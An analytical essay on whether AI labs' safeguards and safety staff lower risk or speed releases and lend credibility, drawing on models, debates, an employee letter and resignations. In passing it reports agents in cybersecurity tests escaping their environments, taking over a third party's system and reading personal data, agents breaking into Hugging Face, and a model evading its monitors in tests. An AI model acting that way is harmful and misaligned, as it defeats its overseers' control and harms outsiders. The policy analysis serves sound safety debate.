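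Karnofsky is a real example of this kind of influence. He spent about a year pushing for the February 2026 revision, which on paper shortened W considerably. But he doubts that any frontier company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026 are some evidence against his view, although those that have ended lasted only weeks.

In his view, the policy worked mainly because staff knew that leadership had publicly backed a goal. Missing it would embarrass the company and might hurt their performance reviews. This gave busy people in other departments a reason to help with the classifiers, and researchers prioritized developing the classifiers largely because of the policy. The people who wrote and enforced the policy therefore created a condition that could delay a release, but also helped the company meet that condition sooner.

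They also affect how much the engineers' speed matters. In the example, the forty-first engineer doesn't change the release date if the lab will wait only two months. If someone persuades the lab to wait up to five months, that engineer brings the release forward by three days, but it still comes almost two months later than under the weaker rule.

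## Does an earlier release with safeguards raise or lower total risk?

If a lab would otherwise have released the model with weaker protection, better safeguards probably lower total risk, even when they bring the release forward. If the lab would otherwise have kept waiting, an earlier release adds weeks in which something can go wrong, and other benefits have to offset that added risk. Either answer could change if releasing one model sooner also brings the next, more dangerous model sooner.

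### What a lab gains by selling sooner

The most obvious link between release and development is money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and at least another $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A lab that releases a model late therefore loses revenue that could have paid for research.

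But Anthropic has plenty of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which covers the company's stock market prospectus, Mowshowitz writes that it had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it at the end of June. The listing in November brought in another $81 billion. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If new models earned 80% of that and a four-week delay eliminated all of their sales for that period, Anthropic would lose about $4.1 billion in revenue, or 3% of the cash it held in June. The real loss would be smaller, because most customers would keep paying for the older models.

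Computing power is the tighter limit. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so money it earned in June 2026 will mostly pay for chips that arrive in the second half of 2027. Suppose an earlier launch earns an extra $1 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on computing for research. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost $103 billion a year once delivered. If research takes about two-thirds of that, as it has recently, the extra money adds 1.5% to a year's research computing. Gan models three racing labs with computing power as the main input to research, and assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of computing power. Progress would then be about 0.7% faster, so a year's worth would arrive less than three days sooner.

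A successful launch can also slow research for a while, because chips that serve the new model can't train its successor until new capacity arrives. Gan treats customers, capability research and safety research as competing for the same chips, and Anthropic does run its computing power as one shared pool.

The effect on rivals is harder to estimate. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it, and each release gives competitors a product to beat. But withholding a model doesn't remove this pressure if everybody knows it exists, as they did with Mythos Preview. Secrecy also has dangers. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a working paper, cites research in which a competitor that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability and raises the risk, as well as research in which a competitor that learns it is far behind gives up.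 A release could therefore spur some labs and discourage others.

A lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Amodei has written that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He may have meant mainly the lead in products on sale, because a lab's own researchers can still use a model that hasn't been released to customers.

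Rules about training and internal use affect development much more directly. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by six weeks, to January, mainly to give itself time to improve security and alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Security engineers can't bring the start forward to December, but if their work is still unfinished in January, each day they save lets training begin a day sooner.

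The same programme also diverts resources from capability research. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving over 100 more. Small-scale research continues during the pretraining delay. Anthropic is also testing a rule against using a new frontier model to make later models more capable until 14 days after its training ends. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Neither wait depends on when the model is released to the public, so a lab could release a model immediately and still develop its successor more slowly.

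An earlier public release therefore seems to speed up development only a little, at least at a lab with as much cash as Anthropic. Meeting the training requirements sooner can speed it up far more.

### Problems that leaders can see

Safeguards work might also do harm by removing a lab's reason to wait, as Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, which makes them unlikely to deploy an AI system until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot, so they may well deploy the system without solving it.

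Suppose a lab's leaders are holding back a very powerful system because of a problem they understand, and the system also has a flaw they don't know about. If researchers solve the known problem in one year instead of two, the lab deploys the system a year earlier, and anyone working on the hidden flaw has one less year to fix it. Dai concludes that for people worried about human extinction, work on problems that leaders understand well has low or even negative value, much like work that makes AI more capable. Making a hidden problem clear to leaders is almost as good as solving it, because they will then wait for a solution.

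When readers asked for examples, Dai named helping terrorists build biological weapons as one of the problems that do delay deployment at most AI companies. A misuse classifier is therefore a nearly perfect example of the work he doubts. The obscure problems he lists in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) include a concentration of power in an economy run by advanced AI and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and no classifier addresses either of these. One reader interested in safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons replied that the post had made them care slightly less about that work.

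Several readers doubted that leaders would stop for a problem just because they could see it. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push a lab into deploying a system even if it had a clearly demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai answered that his argument still holds if one replaces "legible" with "likely to hold up deployment". This narrows the claim a good deal, since it then covers misuse classifiers at a lab that waits for them but not the many visible problems that don't delay deployment.

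A reader who defended safety work at labs gave the example of a flaw in Anthropic's model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave. The reader argued that such a problem would hardly slow Anthropic down, so if a good philosopher declined to work on it, dangerous AI would arrive just as fast with a worse spec. The same reader thought the best time for safety research is shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate problems in experiments and test solutions. The problems will be easy to see by then, so researchers who avoided legible problems would stop work just as it became most productive.

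Dai's critics also disagree with him about how long problems stay hidden. Some expect them to become obvious as AI grows more capable. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 and its pauses in training support this view for some kinds of misalignment, since many executives would have considered such problems speculative a few years earlier. But OpenAI also knew that Astra could evade its monitors in some tests, and did not require a fix before releasing it.

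Another reader agreed that work on legible problems can do harm, but for a different reason. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. He thought it makes the hidden problems worse. This objection applies less to misuse classifiers, which don't train the main model to please anyone. He was also suspicious of Dai's reasoning, because it implies that people should avoid doing something good in case others respond badly. Dai replied that the same argument could defend capability research, since a more capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

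Dai's argument also depends on the delay giving researchers useful time. If Anthropic waits a month for a classifier and trains the next model meanwhile, people studying hidden problems gain a month before the public can use the current model, but little or no time before the next one exists. One reply to Dai noted that a disaster could begin during testing or even training, in which case postponing the release does little about the worst hidden dangers. The argument applies better when a lab has stopped training until its security is good enough, because finishing the security work early then shortens the time before a more capable model exists.

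### Safety research in a race

An older form of this worry concerns what happens if alignment is very hard. Suppose a lab will deploy a powerful system once its leaders think the chance of disaster is below 5%. They estimate 10%, but the true chance is 50%. Some safety research then lowers their estimate to 4% and the true chance to 48%, so the lab deploys a system it would otherwise have held back. The outcome is better if failures come in degrees, because partial progress then makes a failure less harmful, or if the leaders would have deployed the system anyway.

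*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that pursuing safety goals "can sometimes hasten the onset of AI risks", but through a different mechanism from earlier release. Researchers can raise a model's score on a safety test by making the model more capable in general, since more capable models make fewer mistakes. The paper advises researchers to look for methods that improve safety without adding general capabilities. Misuse classifiers easily meet this standard but can still bring a release forward, so meeting it doesn't show whether they increase risk.

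Economists and political scientists have studied when competition cancels the benefit of safety research. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a contest in which each company chooses between a safer system and a more powerful one. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance less risky. Companies can keep the whole benefit as safety, or build something more powerful to beat their rivals, much as drivers with better brakes drive faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that in some settings competition cancels the entire benefit.

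If the companies already build the most powerful systems they can, safety research always lowers the risk, because they can't respond to a breakthrough by increasing performance further. Oddly, in the model, a small safety improvement therefore helps most among companies that care little about safety. Careful companies have been limiting performance, and a small improvement may lead them to stop, so only a large improvement is sure to make them safer.

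In the model, total risk ends up higher than before the breakthrough only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice. Misuse classifiers don't fit the first condition very well. The wider safety margin that Fable 5.1 needed suggests that a given classifier protects less as models improve.

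Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result about safety progress. They imagine two firms that can develop AI at any speed from zero to one. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety by a distance D, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If they pause, safety catches up after

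waiting time = D / g

If AI is six months of full-speed work ahead of safety, the firms have to wait 12 months for safety to catch up at half speed, or eight months at three-quarters speed. Faster safety research shortens the pause, so the firms lose less by pausing and have reason to restrain themselves in more circumstances. In this model, safety work can therefore encourage a slower pace.

Fudenberg and Koh find that even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can, at some levels of danger each firm still races because it expects the other to. They also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for longer before deploying them, because a firm that starts racing can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This slightly favors early release, although outside evaluators inside the labs could provide the same information without a release.

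The model has only one safety threshold for every kind of danger. If misuse safeguards advance quickly and alignment slowly, a lab that looks only at the safeguards will wrongly think safety has caught up, which is essentially Dai's worry.

In Gan's model, the value of extra time depends on how quickly safety researchers learn. Slower development gives them longer to prepare for each more capable model, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangerous models that already exist. Delay would increase the risk if researchers learned nothing in the meantime and the danger came only from having such models around. With Gan's figures, they learn fast enough for delay to help. At full racing speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and arriving one month sooner would raise it to about 77%. By the same arithmetic, arriving three days sooner would add about 0.2 percentage points, so the extra risk from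 earlier revenue is small even on these pessimistic assumptions. A security team whose work lets a training run start a month sooner could add ten times as much.

In Gan's model, more safety work alone lowers risk much less than a limit on speed does. If every lab devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, instead of the 5% Gan starts with, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule that slowed all three labs would cut it to 4.1%.

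### A model with two dangers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model carries 10 units of risk for each unit of deployment (a set number of people using it for a set time). Misuse accounts for 6 of these and misalignment for 4. Safeguards that stop 80% of the misuse would cut the misuse risk to 1.2, and so the risk per unit of deployment to 5.2.

If the safeguards also lead the lab to deploy the model sooner or more widely, some of this benefit disappears. Total risk still falls unless deployment grows by more than 92% (10/5.2 ≈ 1.92).

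Now suppose that misuse accounts for only 2 units and misalignment for 8. The same safeguards reduce the total to 8.4, and growth of about 19% cancels the benefit. In general, if m is the share of the risk that comes from misuse and c is the fraction of misuse the safeguards stop, then

growth that cancels the benefit = 1 / (1 − m × c) − 1

Better classifiers don't help much in the second case. Even if they stopped all misuse, the limit would rise only from 19% to 25%, because the 8 units of misalignment risk would remain.

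| Misuse risk | Misalignment risk | Total with safeguards | Growth in deployment that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 92% |
| 2 | 8 | 8.4 | 19% |
| 2 | 8, of which 6 arise inside the lab | 8.4 | 67% |

The last row allows for misalignment that is dangerous whether or not the public has the model. An earlier or wider release doesn't increase those 6 units of risk, so deployment can grow by 67% before total risk is back at 10. There is good evidence that part of the danger arises inside labs. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four AI agents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Someone had left the environment connected to the internet by mistake. One agent found a stored password, took over a third party's system as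 administrator and read an individual's personal data. OpenAI's agents were also in a test when they broke into Hugging Face. Classifiers that detect misuse by customers would not have prevented either incident.

How much deployment grows depends on what the lab would have done without the safeguards. Suppose a model is replaced after 12 weeks, about as long as Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest public model. If the safeguards are late, the lab waits three weeks, then sells the model without them for the remaining nine. If they are finished on time, the lab sells the model with safeguards for all 12 weeks, which is 33% more deployment. Total risk over the 12 weeks then falls from 90 to about 62 in the first row of the table, but rises to about 101 in the second.

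A lab that would wait as long as necessary for safeguards never sells the model without them, so the comparison with 10 units of risk doesn't apply. If its engineers finish the safeguards three weeks early, the public has a model with 5.2 units of risk for three weeks when it would otherwise have had no model. The safeguards still protect everyone who uses the model, but finishing them faster adds exposure.

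However, customers who can't buy a model may use a competitor's instead. Suppose the competitor's model has weaker safeguards and carries 7 units of risk. If more than 74% of the new model's use would otherwise have gone to the competitor, the earlier release lowers total risk even at the lab that would have waited. It doesn't lower total risk if most of those customers would have used an older, much less dangerous model.

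The example leaves out the next generation of models. If security work lets a lab start training sooner, the misalignment risk inside the lab also arrives sooner, perhaps with less preparation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that faster development in a race leaves researchers less time with AI systems at each level of capability, and that competition draws people away from safety work.

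### What waiting would cost

Security for the weights has the closest link to faster development, but the case for it is also unusually strong. A rival who steals a model gets the results of months of research and escapes the lab's classifiers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One theft could erase that lead, along with the time a careful lab might have spent on a pause. Good security can therefore slow a would-be thief's progress, though it also lets the lab resume development.

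Early access for defenders is valuable because attackers will eventually get similar tools. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Project Glasswing began, so each month of early access was a large part of the head start. But only vetted defenders had that access. The public could not use Fable to search for security flaws until 1 September, when GLM-5.3 was already available. Faster safeguards work would have helped many more defenders during the head start if it had produced, two months sooner, a classifier precise enough to tell a search for flaws from an attack.

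Labs also learn from public use. Amazon's researchers, for example, reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. It is better to find such a weakness in a model that can do limited harm than in a much more powerful successor. Labs learn mostly about misuse this way, because the public includes many people with unusual ideas about how to attack a model. They can learn a good deal about misalignment from internal use, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

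The remaining argument for early release is that a careful lab that waits will let others take the lead. Amodei wrote in November that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. If better safeguards keep a careful lab in the lead, they may reduce risk even when they speed up its releases.

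The argument for releasing early to stay ahead depends on rivals being considerably less careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that subsidizing safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably make a race safer unless those developers are much more safety-conscious than their competitors. Mowshowitz adds that a lab can set a good example from second place. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, though by less, because they care about more than winning. Waiting therefore gives up less safety than the argument assumes, though it achieves far less than a rule that binds everyone. Staying ahead is a better reason to hurry when the alternative is a developer like Zhipu, whose safeguards users can remove, than when it is OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

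## Do safeguards staff restrain a lab or lend it credibility?

Safeguards staff can affect how dangerous a lab is without changing its release dates. They may persuade colleagues to be more careful, or tell the public about dangers they have seen. But some critics think their presence mainly makes a lab look responsible, so governments, customers and recruits put less pressure on it.

Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, gives four reasons for researchers to stay away from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He doubts that anyone can invent general methods for containing AI models as fast as other engineers make them larger and connect them to more systems. He thinks safety research also helps labs sell more useful products, and that competition lets managers move researchers to work they never agreed to do. His last reason is "safety-washing",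 by which he means that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and market its products.

In the debate that followed, Ellen distinguished between actual and perceived safety. A lab depends on the rest of society to keep operating. If it caused a mass catastrophe, staff would leave, customers would stop buying and regulators would shut it down. Short of a catastrophe, outsiders restrict a lab only if they believe its systems are unsafe. Ellen thinks safety teams can do little to make a model meant for every user and purpose safe, but can do a lot to make it look safe. They therefore weaken the outside pressure that he considers the only effective protection. He wrote that he would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people join the labs.

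One critic agreed that better safety teams would do harm if they improved a lab's image much more than its safety, but doubted that they do. The critic argued that imperfect methods might keep AI under control long enough to get important safety research out of it, and that safety staff can also influence a lab in ways other than research. Good work might also make a lab look worse, for instance if staff who monitor dangerous capabilities report alarming results. Ellen replied that a monitoring team is "great marketing" because it implies that the product is powerful enough to need one.

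The critic also doubted that investors or regulators could tell a strong safety team from a weak one. If they can't, a lab's image benefits mostly from having a team at all, and one more good engineer adds protection but little credibility. Another reader similarly argued that if a safety-minded candidate turned down the job, someone less able would take it and the safety-washing would continue almost as effectively.

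### How much pressure would have to disappear?

The disagreement is mostly about the size of the effects, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and strict regulation would halve that. If such regulation is 30% likely, the overall chance of disaster is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 8.5%.

Suppose the lab hires a safety team that cuts the danger by 10%, with or without regulation. The team does net harm only if its effect on the lab's image lowers the chance of regulation from 30% to below 11%. If the team cuts the danger by only 2%, a fall from 30% to about 26% is enough for it to do net harm.

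The argument that safety work lends labs credibility is strongest where that work achieves least. It is fairly weak for misuse classifiers, which stopped most jailbreak attempts in Anthropic's tests, and stronger for alignment, where researchers at the labs admit they have no reliable method. However, success with classifiers might still do harm if it reassured the public about alignment too.

A survey experiment could test for this effect by describing the same AI company to two groups, mentioning its large safety team to only one of them, and asking both how strictly the government should regulate it. Nobody seems to have published one. It would also be evidence if legislators cited a lab's safety team as a reason not to regulate the lab.

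The indirect evidence is mixed. Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice supports Ellen's claim about recruitment. The US government allowed Fable 5 back on sale after its own testers had examined the model's safeguards, so good safeguards did relieve outside pressure. But the government did not simply rely on Anthropic's reputation for safety, which had not prevented the ban.

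Public pressure on AI companies grew in 2026, even as the labs put more people into safety work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites polls in which at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. According to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), Amodei had to answer criticism that his warnings had stoked hostility to AI. Ellen could reply that the pressure would have been stronger still without safety teams. But much of the opposition to data centres concerns electricity bills, and safety teams can't reassure people about those.

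### Ten people at a careless lab

AI safety researchers have debated a scenario that supports trying to influence a lab from within, even under bad conditions. In it, a company is rushing to build powerful AI and claims to care about the risks, but only ten employees take misalignment seriously. They have few allies and can get things done only if the company finds it easier to let them carry on than to fire them.

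The ten could collect evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues. They could also add safety measures that make it harder for an AI to escape or cause other serious damage, or try to align a model well enough to trust it with further safety work. The measures would have to be cheap and create little work for anyone else.

People with experience of large AI companies doubted that many such measures exist. One wrote that almost any useful measure would affect other people's work, partly because the ten would have to keep asking busy colleagues for information. He thought even monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact would make some people's work harder, though probably not by much. Another objection was that a careless company might stop the ten from publishing what they found.

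They also disagreed about how much computing power the group would get. Ten people at a company with 1,000 researchers might expect 1% of it. The original estimate was 3%, because some of the group's requests would be useful to the company for other reasons. A sceptic estimated 0.3%, but thought the group could still do useful safety work with that. Several doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much without unusual political skill.

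OpenAI employs far more than ten such people, but its experience in 2026 fits part of the scenario. Staff were already monitoring internal use and the main training runs before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and afterwards the company extended the monitoring to much more of its work. The incident probably did more to bring about that change than years of persuasion could have, but the company could respond quickly because staff had already built a monitoring system it could expand.

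The scenario also bears on when to resign. One participant, who had spoken to many people who left AI companies over the companies' lack of caution, said most had left because they found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere, rather than in protest. He usually advised people to stay if a company had very few safety staff, but thought one more person mattered much less at Anthropic, which has many. Others pointed out that people who leave may know from experience that they have no influence, so it would be wrong to assume they could have achieved much by staying.

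### What 1,300 employees asked for

The largest public attempt by lab employees to slow AI development is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and more than 1,300 within a week. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They do not ask any lab to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

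| Company | Signatures, evening of 28 July | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These figures come from Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The company with the strongest reputation for safety also had the highest share of staff who publicly said they might need help to slow down. This is some evidence against the claim that safety-minded employees mainly reassure outsiders.

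Some safety staff added comments that were unflattering to their employers. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months" and would eventually face problems that need more time. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. Both comments are in a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, where 267 of the 1,134 people, nearly a quarter, had signed anonymously.

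But Amodei also signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios. The statement therefore shows that employees and leaders agreed on a request to the government, but not that employees can make their leaders do something those leaders oppose.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the statement progress but objected to its reassuring tone. He complained, for example, that the statement's call for "security measures" makes the danger of self-improving AI sound like a problem that ordinary techniques can solve. This is close to Ellen's complaint about safety teams. Mowshowitz thought Soares was too harsh, arguing that security is necessary even if it isn't sufficient, and that stronger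 wording would have meant far fewer signatures.

The statement seems to have added to outside pressure. On 4 August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited it in his office's *STATEMENT* (2026), where he called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI". The voluntary accord that the White House reached with six companies in September fell well short of that.

### Why some left and others stayed

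Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and was the first author of its 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, resigned on 9 February 2026. His letter listed his achievements, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and "actually putting those defences into production", as Gizmodo quoted it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* reports that he wanted work that better reflected his values. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI or bioweapons. Gizmodo called the letter extremely vague.

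Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He now works at Anthropic, so his expertise moved to another frontier lab.

The resignation that attracted the most attention came from Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who helped make models more capable. He had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, which he left on 8 September 2026 after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that pressure to move fast would make teams skip steps. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying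 AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the safety work real but inadequate against that pressure.

Two safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, though he thought the risk from current models was low. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI, wrote that developers have methods to "nudge" AI towards better behaviour but nothing that aligns it robustly. He said he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to reduce the chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

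These posts are the best evidence that safety staff do more than make labs look good. Both men told a huge audience that their employer could not yet control the technology it was trying to build. In 2024, by contrast, 13 current and former employees of leading labs wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, according to The Hill. But a company that lets its staff say such things may gain a reputation for honesty. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", quoted by paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. He then published a plan that involved continuing to build.

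| Person | Job | Approximate views of the resignation post |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2024 | Safety research at OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Safeguards research at Anthropic | 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining at Anthropic | 169 million within five days |

One reader of Ellen's post had predicted that people would dismiss an "AI safety person" who warns of disaster more easily than an engineer who builds the models. Coxon's post fits this prediction, but other explanations are at least as likely. Coxon was much more specific than Sharma, and opposition to data centres had grown since February. Lichtenberg also describes how repetition alone can make an idea seem more plausible, so the number of views is weak evidence that Coxon was right.

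Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. It is unclear whether Coxon's resignation contributed to Anthropic's delays later in the autumn, because Amodei had already signed the July statement. Hubinger and Marks probably helped Coxon by staying at the company, which let them confirm parts of the warning as insiders.

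### Who can say no?

Few safeguards staff have the formal power to refuse a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can presumably block a launch by withholding approval, but is also a senior company official, so the veto is not independent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, and Google DeepMind does not publicly identify who decides.

None of the three frameworks appears to give an individual evaluator, red-teamer or engineer the right to stop a release. These employees' test results can make a release hard to justify, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, but someone else decides how to respond. At OpenAI, staff have more direct power over training than over releases, because they are supposed to pause an activity if they can't quickly rule out a serious security alarm.

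The job of most safeguards engineers is to make a release possible by meeting its conditions. They have neither a veto nor an advisory role in the launch decision, though the lab can still praise their commitment to safety. An engineer who thinks a launch is unwise can object or resign. They can also report a breach of the lab's policy, but an unwise launch may not breach it.

As a group, though, these engineers have power that no framework mentions. If a lab really won't release a model without a working classifier, the people who build classifiers could delay the release by refusing to finish one. The lab could quickly replace one or two of them, but not the whole team. OpenAI's staff used collective pressure in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. But no safeguards team is known to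 have used such pressure to stop a launch.

This power may not last. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. If AI can also build and test most of a lab's safeguards, the lab will need fewer people's cooperation to meet its own conditions, and a threat to resign will matter less. Mowshowitz expects employees to lose their leverage over time and urges them to organise and speak up while they still have it.
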